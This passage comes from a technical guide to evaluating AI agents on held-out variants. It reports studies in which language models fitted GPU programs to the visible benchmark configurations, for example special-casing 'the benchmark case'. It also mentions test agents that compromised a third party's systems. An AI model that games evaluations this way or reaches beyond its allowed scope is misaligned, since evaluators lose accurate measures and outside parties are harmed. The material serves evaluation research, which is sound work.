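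Evaluators can use the visible configuration to check the test itself. If B usually repairs the visible machine 80% of the time but only 20% on the day of the final test, the test set-up is probably at fault, and B's failures on the variants are weak evidence about B. Evaluators should rebuild the visible machine with the program that generates the variants, keeping the old folder and names. If B fails on the rebuilt machine too, the program has probably broken something.

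### Keeping variants secret and replacing them

Held-out variants are hard to keep secret when the agent runs on a commercial model, because everything the agent reads passes through the developer's servers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have exposed its private test set. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

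The agent must not be able to reach the answers or the unused variants. ExploitGym blocks most internet access, but such restrictions can fail. OpenAI describes an incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. Hidden material is safer on machines with no connection to the test.

Recent material is another option, because a model can't have trained on events that happened after its training data ends. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 became public after 1 January 2026, later than the knowledge cutoff of any model they tested. But such a set soon goes out of date. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1's knowledge extends to June 2026, so its training data could include reports of all 12 attacks.

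## What happens when solutions are repeatedly selected for their score on visible configurations?

Agents often write a program, see its score on the visible configurations, revise the program and test it again. Choosing the best of ten simulated robot policies made the winner look better than it was, even though those policies didn't change in response to their scores. An agent that sees its scores can also fit each new version to the configurations used to score it.

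*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied this with programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Three language models tried to make the programs faster, and a loop kept each version that raised the visible score. For 16 (30%) of the 53 programs that became faster on the visible configurations, the improvement did not carry over to a held-out variant.

### The search loop and its two scores

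The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Ten of the tasks are scientific calculations, such as Fourier transforms, from a benchmark that Gallego introduced in *Metal-Sci* (2026). The other 12, named Metal-ZK, are cryptographic calculations. Each task has a simple starting program, three visible configurations and one held-out variant. The configurations differ in details such as input size. The instructions require a program that works in general.

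Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The model receives the task, the best program so far, and the speed and correctness of its last attempt on each visible configuration.
2. It writes a new version.
3. The test software runs the new version on the three visible configurations and calculates a score.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the new version replaces the old one.

Most searches ran for 10 to 15 rounds. The test software ran the final program on the held-out variant only after the search ended, and the model never saw the result.

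Let κ be a program, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ the visible configurations, and σ* the held-out variant. The visible score is

S(κ) = [f(κ, σ₁) f(κ, σ₂) f(κ, σ₃)]^(1/3) × χ(κ, σ₁) χ(κ, σ₂) χ(κ, σ₃),

and the held-out score is

Φ(κ) = f(κ, σ*) × χ(κ, σ*).

Here f is the program's speed as a fraction of the highest speed the hardware could reach on that configuration. χ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not, so one wrong output on any visible configuration makes S zero. The first part of S is a geometric mean, so doubling the speed on any one configuration raises the score by 26%.

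A program's gain is its final score divided by the starting program's score. Gallego counted a gain of at least 1.05 on the visible configurations as a win. He counted the win as transferring if the program was also correct on the held-out variant and had a gain of at least 1.05 there.

The final program runs unchanged on the variant, so this tests whether the solution transfers. A model that started from scratch on the variant might well write a fast program for it.

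### Why 16 gains did not transfer

The 65 completed searches produced 32 wins on the cryptographic tasks, 9 of which failed to transfer, and 21 wins on the scientific tasks, 7 of which failed to transfer. Gallego examined each failure and assigned it a cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example | Visible gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 9 | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
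| Wrong results on an untested path | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, table look-up proof | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Overfitting to data statistics | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting points into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |

#### Fingerprinting

Sumcheck is a method for proving that a long sum is correct. The program has to multiply the entries of d tables, and d was 2 in every visible configuration. In the fourth round, Opus made the program check the value of d. If d was 2, which Opus described as "the benchmark case", the program ran hand-optimised code with only three multiplications per pair of entries. For any other d, it ran a general loop, and improving that loop could not raise the score on the visible configurations.

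The held-out variant had d = 3, so the program ran the general loop. It was correct there but 10% slower than the program Opus had started with. A large speedup was possible on the variant, since GPT-5.5's program for the same task was 4.28 times as fast as the starting program there and 10.1 times as fast on the visible configurations.

The variant also used a different number system from the visible configurations, so the cause of the first program's loss is less certain. When Gallego repeated the search, Opus optimised multiplication only in the visible number system and did not add a test of d. The visible gain was 5.3 and the held-out gain was 0.89. Further tests showed that the number system caused this second program's loss. The same tests on the first program would show how much of its loss came from the special treatment of d = 2.

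In a simpler case, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform program had fast code for inputs of length 32, 64 and 128, the three visible sizes. For any other length it used a textbook method whose work grows with the square of the length. Gallego calculates that at the held-out length of 256, this method takes about 32 times as much arithmetic as the starting program. The program ran 2.95 times as fast as the starting program on the visible sizes, but only 0.23 times as fast on the held-out size, or about four times slower.

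A program can also depend on its configuration without testing for it. For a kind of multiplication used in cryptography, Opus rewrote a shared routine to use a small table. The visible configurations use the routine three times in each thread of the calculation, but the held-out variant uses it 15 times, so the tables no longer fit in the processor's fastest memory. The gain fell from 2.10 to 0.34. In ten rounds of written reasoning, Opus never mentioned the mode that the variant used. Fingerprinting seems too strong a word for this, because nothing in the program identifies the configuration.

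#### Wrong results on an untested path

One cryptographic task is part of a proof that every entry in a list appears in a table. Gemini wrote code for two number systems, although the visible configurations used only one. The code for the other contained a constant of about 9 billion that was too large by 5. This code never ran on the visible configurations, so no feedback could have revealed the mistake. The program's output on the held-out variant was wrong. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant and kept a gain of 27.2 on the variant, down from 46.0.

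The other failure of this kind was in a program Opus wrote to draw random samples. The program had separate code for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the code for 32 in every other case. With 24 dimensions, the samples were wrong.

#### Overfitting to data statistics

Another task sorts points on a curve into numbered buckets and adds up the points in each. The visible configurations spread the points evenly over the buckets, but the held-out variant puts about 38% of them in one bucket. Gemini's program gave each bucket to a single thread, which handled the bucket's points one after another. This is fast when each thread has about one point, but with the skewed data most threads wait for the one with the crowded bucket.

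Opus's program also assumed that the points would be evenly spread. It kept a list sized for that case and switched to a slow method when the list overflowed. Its gain fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counts as transfer because it is above 1.05. The 30% therefore leaves out some programs that lost most of their advantage. However, no program in the study achieved a large gain on the skewed data, so part of the loss may be because that variant is harder.

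S can also favour a narrow improvement because of how it averages speeds. In a simulation of magnetism, Opus's winning program ran at 0.96 times the starting program's speed on the two larger visible grids. Its overall gain of 1.13 came entirely from the smallest grid, where it must have been more than 1.5 times as fast. The held-out grid was one of the larger ones, and there the program ran at 0.94 times the starting program's speed.

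#### No room for improvement

The number-theoretic transform is a relative of the Fourier transform that works with whole numbers. Gemini's gain of 1.40 was real, but it came mostly from small inputs, where the limit was the speed of calculation. On the held-out input of about a million numbers, the limit was how fast the chip could move data to and from memory. The starting program had already reached that limit, so the improvement did not show up on this variant.

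### Did the models game the benchmark?

Gallego calls most of these failures gaming, though nobody told the models to game anything. Engineers often write special code for a common case, and a program with such code can still be correct in every other case. Opus's sumcheck program was 8.14 times as fast on the visible configurations, so its success was valid, though brittle. That figure would mislead only a reader who expected the same speed-up on other configurations.

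There is some evidence that the failures developed during the search. For three searches, Gallego later ran each successive best program on the held-out variant. The visible and held-out scores moved together until the model introduced the specialised code. After that, the visible score kept rising, while the held-out score fell below its starting level or the output became wrong. The study has no comparison in which the models wrote programs without seeing any scores, so it can't show how much of the specialisation came from feedback and how much from tendencies the models already had.

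The sumcheck instructions did not prevent this. They prohibited building the configuration's values into the program as constants, but Opus's program complied because it read d while running and then compared it with 2.

Searching the code for such comparisons is an easy way to find the obvious cases, but it would miss the routine that ran out of fast memory and the constant that was off by 5. A held-out test that checked only correctness would have missed all nine fingerprinting cases, so the test has to measure speed as well. Eight of the nine programs ran slower on the variant than the programs they had replaced.

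### When the instructions reveal the held-out variant

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions disclosed the held-out variant by mistake. One of these tasks computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Its description gave the variant's exact settings, and Gemini wrote a branch for them. The program's gain was 10.4 on the visible configurations and 15.7 on the variant. Four programs with code of this kind passed the held-out test, and Gallego counts them among the 37 wins that transferred.

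Once the agent knows the variant, it is in effect another visible configuration, and a failure to generalise can look like transfer. Suppose the agent learns from the instructions for repairing the web service that the settings file will be in /etc/app during the final test. It could write a patch that tries both that folder and the one used in the visible configuration. The patch would pass both tests but fail on a machine that uses a third folder.

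Special code for several values is a problem when a model optimises the known values and neglects the rest, but it isn't always a sign of overfitting. On another hashing task, the instructions listed three possible widths, and Opus wrote code for each and optimised all three equally. Its gain on the held-out width was small (1.06) but real.

Gallego tested the effect of the disclosures by running new searches on the three tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with the variant's details removed. The table shows the gain on the variant and marks the programs that had special code for the variant.

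| Task | Model | Variant disclosed | Variant not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hash | Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Keccak hash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30 (special code) | 11.01 |
| Keccak hash | GPT-5.5 | 10.49 (special code) | 10.53 |
| Kyber transform | Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Kyber transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.31 (special code) | 0.68 |
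| Hash chain | Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| Hash chain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33 (special code) | 20.32 |
| Hash chain | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79 (special code) |

Four programs had special code for the variant when the instructions disclosed it, but none of the four had such code when the instructions left it out. Yet the number of programs that passed the held-out test barely changed, from 7 of 9 with disclosure to 8 of 9 without.

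The special code was unnecessary for the Keccak hash and the hash chain because their variants use the same core calculation as the visible configurations, so a program optimised for one is fast on the other. The Kyber variant, however, changes the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, from 3329 to 8380417. When GPT-5.5 was told about this change, it wrote fast code for both numbers and achieved a gain of 2.31 on the variant. Without that information, it produced a program that ran slower on the variant than the starting program. According to Gallego, telling the model about the change had concealed a failure to generalise.

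That reading is plausible, but the Kyber scores are weak evidence for it. The other two models' results changed just as much in the opposite direction, although neither had written special code for the variant. Each condition had only one search, so chance could explain all three changes. The disappearance of the special code is stronger evidence that the disclosure affected what the models wrote.

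GPT-5.5 prepared for the hash chain variant even after the details were removed from the instructions. Its program transferred because it had written and optimised code for a range of widths, including the held-out width of 32 bytes, which is standard in a published signature scheme. Leaving a variant out of the instructions doesn't keep it secret if the model can work it out from public standards.

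### How far to trust the 30%

All the results come from one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and one search per task-model pair. Gallego presents the study as evidence that these failures occur and of how they work, not as a comparison of models. When three of Opus's searches were repeated, a hash-chain program transferred again and the sumcheck program failed again, but for a different reason. The failure caused by running out of fast memory did not recur, because none of the ten new versions beat the starting program. So the failure rate for any one task could easily differ in another run.

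Measurement noise matters only for the small differences. Repeated measurements of the same program usually varied by less than 1%, but by about 10% for the number-theoretic transform. Noise can't explain a drop from 8.14 to 0.90, though it might explain a held-out gain of 0.97.

The causes in the table are also partly a matter of judgement. The language model Claude Fable 5 assigned them, citing a specific piece of code or measurement for each, and Gallego then reviewed the results. A second language-model grader, which had not seen the first set of grades, examined the 16 failures and five programs that had prepared for several values. The two graders agreed on 15 of the 21 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the simpler question of whether a program had gamed the test or was harmless, they agreed on 18.

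Two of the disagreements were about fingerprinting cases in which the model had added no test for the configuration, including the routine that ran out of fast memory. Two others were about whether small losses came from overfitting or noise. The split of nine, two, three and two is therefore less certain than the total of 16, which depends only on measured speed and correctness.

### The reusable holdout

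Statisticians had studied the same problem in human researchers. In machine-learning competitions, teams submit models, see their scores on a hidden set of data (the holdout), and submit improved models. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the holdout score is accurate only if the model is independent of the holdout data. Once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model is no longer independent of that data.

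Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the error can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No method can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in training. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout, because each attribute correlated slightly with the holdout labels by chance and the analyst's selection made these correlations add up instead of canceling out.

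Their solution, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns. When the analyst asks how well a model does, the algorithm compares the model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The analyst can then use the holdout to answer a huge number of questions, provided few of them expose overfitting. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simpler rule for competitions, publishing a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so that teams can't build on small accidental improvements.

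### A bound on what feedback can do

The less feedback an agent has received, the fewer ways it can have fitted its solution to the visible configurations. Gallego uses an argument from this earlier work to put a number on the risk:

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of visible configurations, which the evaluators draw independently and at random from the population.
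- B is the range of possible scores on one configuration, so B = 1 if scores run from 0 to 1.
- k is the total amount of feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.
- β is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
- r is the margin. With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the search has a visible average that exceeds its true average over the population by more than r.

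The derivation starts with a single program chosen before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the program's visible average is too high by more than r to e^(−2Nr²/B²). During a search, each new program depends on the feedback so far. k bits of feedback can take at most 2^k forms, so the search could have proposed at most 2^(k+1) different programs, including the starting one. The probability that any of their averages is too high by more than r is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, 2^(k+1) e^(−2Nr²/B²). Setting this equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

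Consider a search with ten rounds in which the model learns only whether each version beat the best so far. That is one bit per round, so k = 10. With N = 3 and β = 0.05,

r = B√((11 × 0.693 + 2.996) / 6) = B√1.77 ≈ 1.33B.

Scores span a range of B, so the visible average can't exceed the true average by more than B. A margin of 1.33B is therefore too wide to be informative.

The actual searches gave the models much more feedback than that. Recording three speeds as 64-bit numbers in each of ten rounds takes 1,920 bits.

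| Feedback over ten rounds | k | Margin with three configurations | Configurations needed for a margin of 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or not | 10 | 1.33B | About 530 |
| Three exact speeds per round | 1,920 | 14.9B | About 67,000 |

The bound covers the worst possible search, so a large margin isn't evidence that overfitting happened. The small number of configurations is a problem even without feedback. For a single program chosen in advance and tested on three random configurations, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.71B. The held-out test avoids feedback but used only one variant per task, so a good result there guarantees little about the rest of the population. In any case, Gallego picked the benchmark's visible configurations from a regular series of sizes rather than drawing them at random.

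Repeated selection can inflate the visible score even when each round returns only one bit. Gallego proves this with an artificial search over configurations of several equally common types. For each pair of types, the search compares a neutral program with one that is fast on the first type and slow on the second. The result shows which type happens to be more common among the visible configurations. The final program is fast on that type in each pair and slow on the other, so its visible score is high, but over the whole population the fast and slow cases cancel out. In a simulation with 48 visible configurations of 12 types, and the largest possible difference between fast and slow, six comparisons inflated the score by about 14 points out of 100.

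### Values that an agent can list

That search works only if a program can tell the types apart and treat each one differently. How easy this is depends on the axis, the dimension along which configurations vary. An axis is enumerable if it has so few likely values that an agent can guess and prepare for each. The modulus in the Kyber task is an example, because published cryptographic schemes use only a handful of moduli, such as 3329, 8380417 and 12289. A program with a branch for each would pass a test on any of them and might still be slow or wrong for every other modulus.

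Now suppose the evaluators choose the size of the input from about 100,000 roughly equally likely values. A program with 100 branches for particular sizes would have at most about a 0.1% chance of containing the right one. In general, if a program names L values and the likeliest value has probability μ, the chance of a match is at most Lμ. Gallego also proves that the expected inflation of the visible score is at most

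2σL√(μ/N),

where σ is the most that a branch can raise or lower the score. With L = 128, N = 2,048 and μ = 1/100,000, this is 0.018σ. On an enumerable axis with 128 equally likely values, the artificial search inflated the score by about 0.14σ in simulation, roughly eight times as much.

For the web service, the settings file's location is an enumerable axis if it is always one of five standard folders, because a patch could try all five. If the folder has a long random name, the patch has to find the file some other way.

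A wide range helps only if the evaluators don't choose an obvious value from it. Sizes in computing are often powers of two, and two of GPT-5.5's programs for grid simulations had special code for such sizes. The held-out grids were 1,536 and 192 cells wide, which are not powers of two, so both programs had to use general code that the search had not optimised.

Overfitting to data statistics can persist on any axis, because the program doesn't have to identify a value. Gemini's bucket program relied on points being spread evenly, as they would be in countless data sets, and it had no list of configurations. A program can also cover thousands of values at once by branching on a range, such as all sizes below 10,000. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, branches on ranges inflated the visible score more than 40 times as much as branches on single values.

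The skewed data exposed Gemini's program because it changed the property the program relied on. Drawing more random data of the same kind would not have exposed it, just as testing a robot policy in new simulators with the same faulty physics does not reveal that the policy exploits the fault.

### Searches that overfit less

Repeated selection often does less damage than the worst case allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models for eight data sets. Where scoring used individual examples, the validation set had at least 5,000. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. With 5,000 examples, up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, their version of the bound gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the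 seventh. Both margins are small enough to be useful, unlike the margin for three GPU configurations.

Bertran and colleagues also summarised each agent's strategy in a prompt of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The fresh agents largely matched the original results, so the strategies can't have depended on many details of the validation examples. Agents did overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data.

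Some apparent overfitting may just be noise. Earlier work on agents in machine-learning competitions found that choosing the final model by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, attribute the decline in earlier agents' results to unreliable scoring, such as random changes in how the data was split and bugs that inflated some scores. Their agent used the same split throughout, could not see the answers, and chose its final model on data not used in the search. Its average percentile rank rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. If the agent had been memorising the validation data, its rank should have fallen as the search went on.

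When a search has very little data to fit, it can fit that data almost perfectly without getting better at predicting new cases. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could test its ideas on six models, while the researchers held back a seventh. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

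More visible configurations with d = 2 would not have fixed the sumcheck program, though. The guarantees for large data sets apply to new examples from the same population, and in that task every visible configuration had d = 2 while the variant had d = 3. The length of the description would not have been a warning sign either, since "optimise the case d = 2" fits easily into 32 tokens.

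## How large is the gap, and how many variants are needed to measure it?

Suppose a third agent, C, repairs the visible web service in 90 of 100 runs. The evaluators then draw four held-out variants at random and run C 25 times on each.

| What changed | Successes in 25 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folder of the settings file | 22 | 88% |
| Name of the settings file | 21 | 84% |
| Format of the error log | 3 | 12% |
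| Name of the service | 20 | 80% |

C averages 66% on the variants, so its transfer gap is 24 percentage points. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically lands from the true value. For a success rate P from n independent runs, it equals √(P(1−P)/n). With P = 0.66 and n = 100, that is 4.7 points, so a gap of 24 points looks far too large to be due to chance.

But the 100 runs are not independent evidence about other variants. All 25 runs on the third machine had the same log, so anything in the log that made C fail once was there in every run. Another 25 runs would give a better estimate of C's success rate with that log, but no information about how C would do with a different one.

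For a claim about other variants, the evaluators have only four observations, one success rate per variant. The four rates have a standard deviation of 36 points, so the standard error is 36/√4 = 18 points. The gap is now only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so a different draw of four variants could easily have shown no gap.

### More variants or more runs

Let V be the number of variants, m the number of runs on each, and τ² the variance of p(v) between variants. The variance of the average success rate is then

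τ²/V + (average of p(v)(1 − p(v)))/(Vm),

and the standard error is its square root. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive this for agents that attempt each of a set of tasks several times. The measured rate on a variant differs from the population average for two reasons. The variant may be easier or harder than most, which contributes τ², and m runs only estimate p(v), which contributes p(v)(1 − p(v))/m. Averaging over V independent variants divides both contributions by V, but more runs per variant reduce only the sampling noise.

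For C, τ² is about 0.125 and the average of p(v)(1 − p(v)) is about 0.13. The choice of variants therefore accounts for 96% of the variance. If these estimates are right, other ways of allocating the runs would have given the following standard errors.

| Variants | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 18.0 points |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 17.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 11.8 points |
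| 20 | 5 | 100 | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 6.2 points |

Ten times as many runs on the same four machines would have added almost no information. C's 100 runs provided about as much information as eight runs, each on a different variant.

This mistake is common in other sciences, where it is called pseudoreplication (*GYROval*, 2026). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured its effect on real tests by computing clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated results on related questions. On a set of mathematics problems that each appear in several languages, much as a task appears in several variants, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On a reading test with several questions per passage, it was three times the ordinary one.

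The relative size of the two sources of variance differs from test to test, so evaluators need pilot data to estimate it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats for a Claude Sonnet agent on 87 tasks. At that ratio, running each task five times instead of once would shrink the standard error by only about 9%. Variants of a single task may well differ less than separate tasks do, which would make repeats more useful.

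Evaluators can also work backwards from the gap they want to detect. If they know the visible score precisely, a sample-size rule adapted from Miller gives

V = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + (average of p(v)(1 − p(v)))/m) / δ²,

where δ is the size of the gap. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With C's variances, detecting a gap of 20 points takes about 51 variants with one run each, 30 with five runs each, or 26 with 25 runs each. A gap of 10 points takes four times as many. If a program generates the variants cheaply, single runs on many variants are the best way to estimate the average, though they can't show which variants the agent finds hard.

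When there are many tasks, evaluators can build a visible configuration and a held-out variant of each one and, for each task, subtract one score from the other. This removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between tasks. Miller recommends the same pairing for comparing two models on the same questions.

### Which population the error bar describes

The standard error of 18 points applies to claims about the whole population of variants. If the evaluators care only about these four machines, the choice of variants adds no uncertainty, and the standard error is 3.6 points. The simple formula's figure of 4.7 points is wrong in both cases. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 2026 guidance from the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for questions, calling performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions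 "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalized accuracy.

Variants of one task are not enough to support a claim about other tasks. The 1,040 attempts behind each score in the capture-the-flag study came from only 16 puzzles, so for a claim about new puzzles the sample size is closer to 16. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) handles this by resampling whole questions, each with all its reworded versions. It also reports that in 38 of 56 comparisons with small open models, the score on a benchmark's original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction.

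Those differences are a reason for caution about C as well, because its visible configuration might be easy even for an agent that had never seen it. To attribute the gap to familiarity, the evaluators would need several visible configurations or a control agent that had seen none of the machines.

Error bars become unreliable with few variants. The usual 95% interval for C, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 31% to an impossible 101%. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. Intervals of this kind also rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several methods on simulated clustered questions and favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly, but no method can make up for having only four variants.

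### The variant at 12%

C's 66% average does not describe its performance on any of the four machines. C succeeded in 84% of its runs on the three machines with a familiar log, but in only 12% of its runs on the machine without one. Bad luck does not explain the low score, because if C's true success rate on that machine were 66%, the chance of three or fewer successes in 25 runs would be less than one in a million. The evaluators can therefore be confident that C has trouble on that machine, even though they know little about the population average.

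They should report that variant separately, because readers may have a different mix of servers and can't adjust for it from the average alone. If 5% of a company's servers have such logs and C does equally badly on all of them, it will repair about 80% of the company's services. If half have them, it will repair 48%.

Agents in real tests can also be consistently weak on one group of cases. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, sorts its tasks into three groups by whether the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. When a task counted as solved only if the agent got it right on all three attempts, 11 of 13 agents scored 0% in the "divert" group, and the best agent scored 11%.

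A group average can be useful if its weights don't depend on how many tests each group contains. Burnell and colleagues divide test cases into cells by features such as the size and distance of a reward, then average the cells' success rates, so extra easy trials in one cell hardly affect the result. Their breakdown also distinguished two agents with similar overall success rates. One did well whenever rewards were large and close, while the other failed unpredictably across the whole range.

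### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose instead that a finished patch works on every variant the evaluators try. If a share f of the population would break it, the chance that n randomly drawn variants all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Variants passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the failing share |
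|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten passes out of ten are therefore compatible with a patch that fails on a quarter of all machines.

The 5% bound assumes the evaluators drew the variants independently and at random from the population of interest. If they wrote 59 variants by hand and gave all of them the same log format, the bound does not apply to machines with other log formats. If a program generated the variants, the bound applies only to the machines that program can produce, weighted by how often it produces each kind.

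For an agent that starts afresh and attempts each variant once, the bound applies to its average failure rate, because luck also affects each attempt. Repeating the runs on one machine bounds only the failure rate on that machine. Even after 25 successes in 25 runs, the failure rate there could still be 11%. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every run succeeds, which is not evidence that the agent will always succeed.

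### Difference, ratio or worst variant

The transfer gap is the difference between an agent's visible and held-out scores, but evaluators can also divide the held-out score by the visible one or report the score on the worst variant. The difference and the ratio can rank agents differently.

| Visible | Held-out | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 30 points | 0.68 |
| 40% | 10% | 30 points | 0.25 |
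| 4% | 1% | 3 points | 0.25 |

An agent can't lose more points than it scored on the original environment, so the difference is always small when that score is low. The ratio avoids this problem, but it becomes unstable at low scores. With 100 runs on each, the last row comes from four successes on the original and one on the variants, so one more success on the variants would double the ratio.

When scores are near their maximum, both the difference and the ratio can fail to show a real loss of skill. If the tasks are easy enough, a weakened agent still passes nearly all of them, so the difference is close to zero and the ratio close to one. A drop from 99% to 97% looks negligible by either measure, although it triples the number of failures. The environment can also limit scores, as when a chip's memory speed prevents a program from running any faster.

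Rabanser and colleagues cap their robustness ratio at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better after a change. The cap makes scores easier to compare but introduces a small downward bias. Even when a change has no effect, the second score will fall below the first by chance about half the time, and the cap keeps chance gains from offsetting these drops. Most of the models they tested scored close to the cap, and they call for benchmarks that can generate more varied conditions.

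The worst variant matters most when one failure would be serious. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments for outside evaluators, suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. But the lowest score tends to fall as evaluators add variants, even if all the variants are equally hard. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every variant and gets ten runs on each, its lowest score averages about 67% with four variants and 55% with 20. Evaluators can correct for this by running the worst variant again and reporting only the new runs.

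### Success at least once and success every time

Repeated runs also let evaluators estimate pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). On a single variant with independent attempts, these are 1 − (1 − p(v))ᵏ and p(v)ᵏ. Evaluators have to calculate them for each variant before averaging, because applying the formulas to the overall success rate gives the wrong answer. The table treats C's four measured rates as exact.

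| | Calculated for each variant, then averaged | Calculated from the 66% average |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 87% | 99.5% |
| pass^5 | 32% | 13% |

The average overstates how much retries help, since C has less than a 50% chance of succeeding even once in five attempts on the machine with the new log. It also understates how consistent C is on the other three machines.

Even the 32% is slightly too high, because raising a measured rate to the fifth power overstates pass^5 on average, as Milletarì and Kundu explain. They prefer to use the share of all possible groups of five runs in which every run succeeded, which is 29% for C.

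The right measure depends on how much harm a failure does. Someone who can check the result and try again, as an attacker often can, cares about pass@k, while a company that lets an agent change customers' records unsupervised needs a high pass^k. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that studies of attacks on AI systems often compare single-attempt success rates with best-of-many rates. They liken this to judging a new treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

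*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) applied these measures to 18 models. Each model attempted 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs and completed 89.4% of tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times.

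Milletarì and Kundu then used the same benchmark, with error bars based on their variance formula, to compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after further reinforcement learning. Its average success rate rose in all five business areas, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Even in banking support, where the average rose most, from 47.9% to 62.4%, the measured success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks.

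## What does partial credit show, and when does it mislead?

A success rate gives an agent that stops one step short of repairing the web service the same score as one that never opens the error log. Evaluators can tell them apart by giving partial credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches. A checkpoint is an intermediate result, such as finding the settings file.

Suppose a task has four steps that must be done in order, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. Evaluators could give this agent three very different scores.

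| What evaluators measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success at each step, starting from a prepared state | Average of four scores of 50% | 50% |
| Share of checkpoints reached in full runs | (50% + 25% + 12.5% + 6.25%) / 4 | 23.4% |
| End-to-end success | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |

For the first score, evaluators set up the machine as if the earlier steps were done and start the agent there. In a full run, the agent can try the second step only if it has passed the first.

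The scores also rise by different amounts as the agent improves. If its success rate at each step rises to 80%, the scores become 80%, 59% and 41%. End-to-end success has risen more than sixfold, which could look like a sudden leap to someone who saw only that score.

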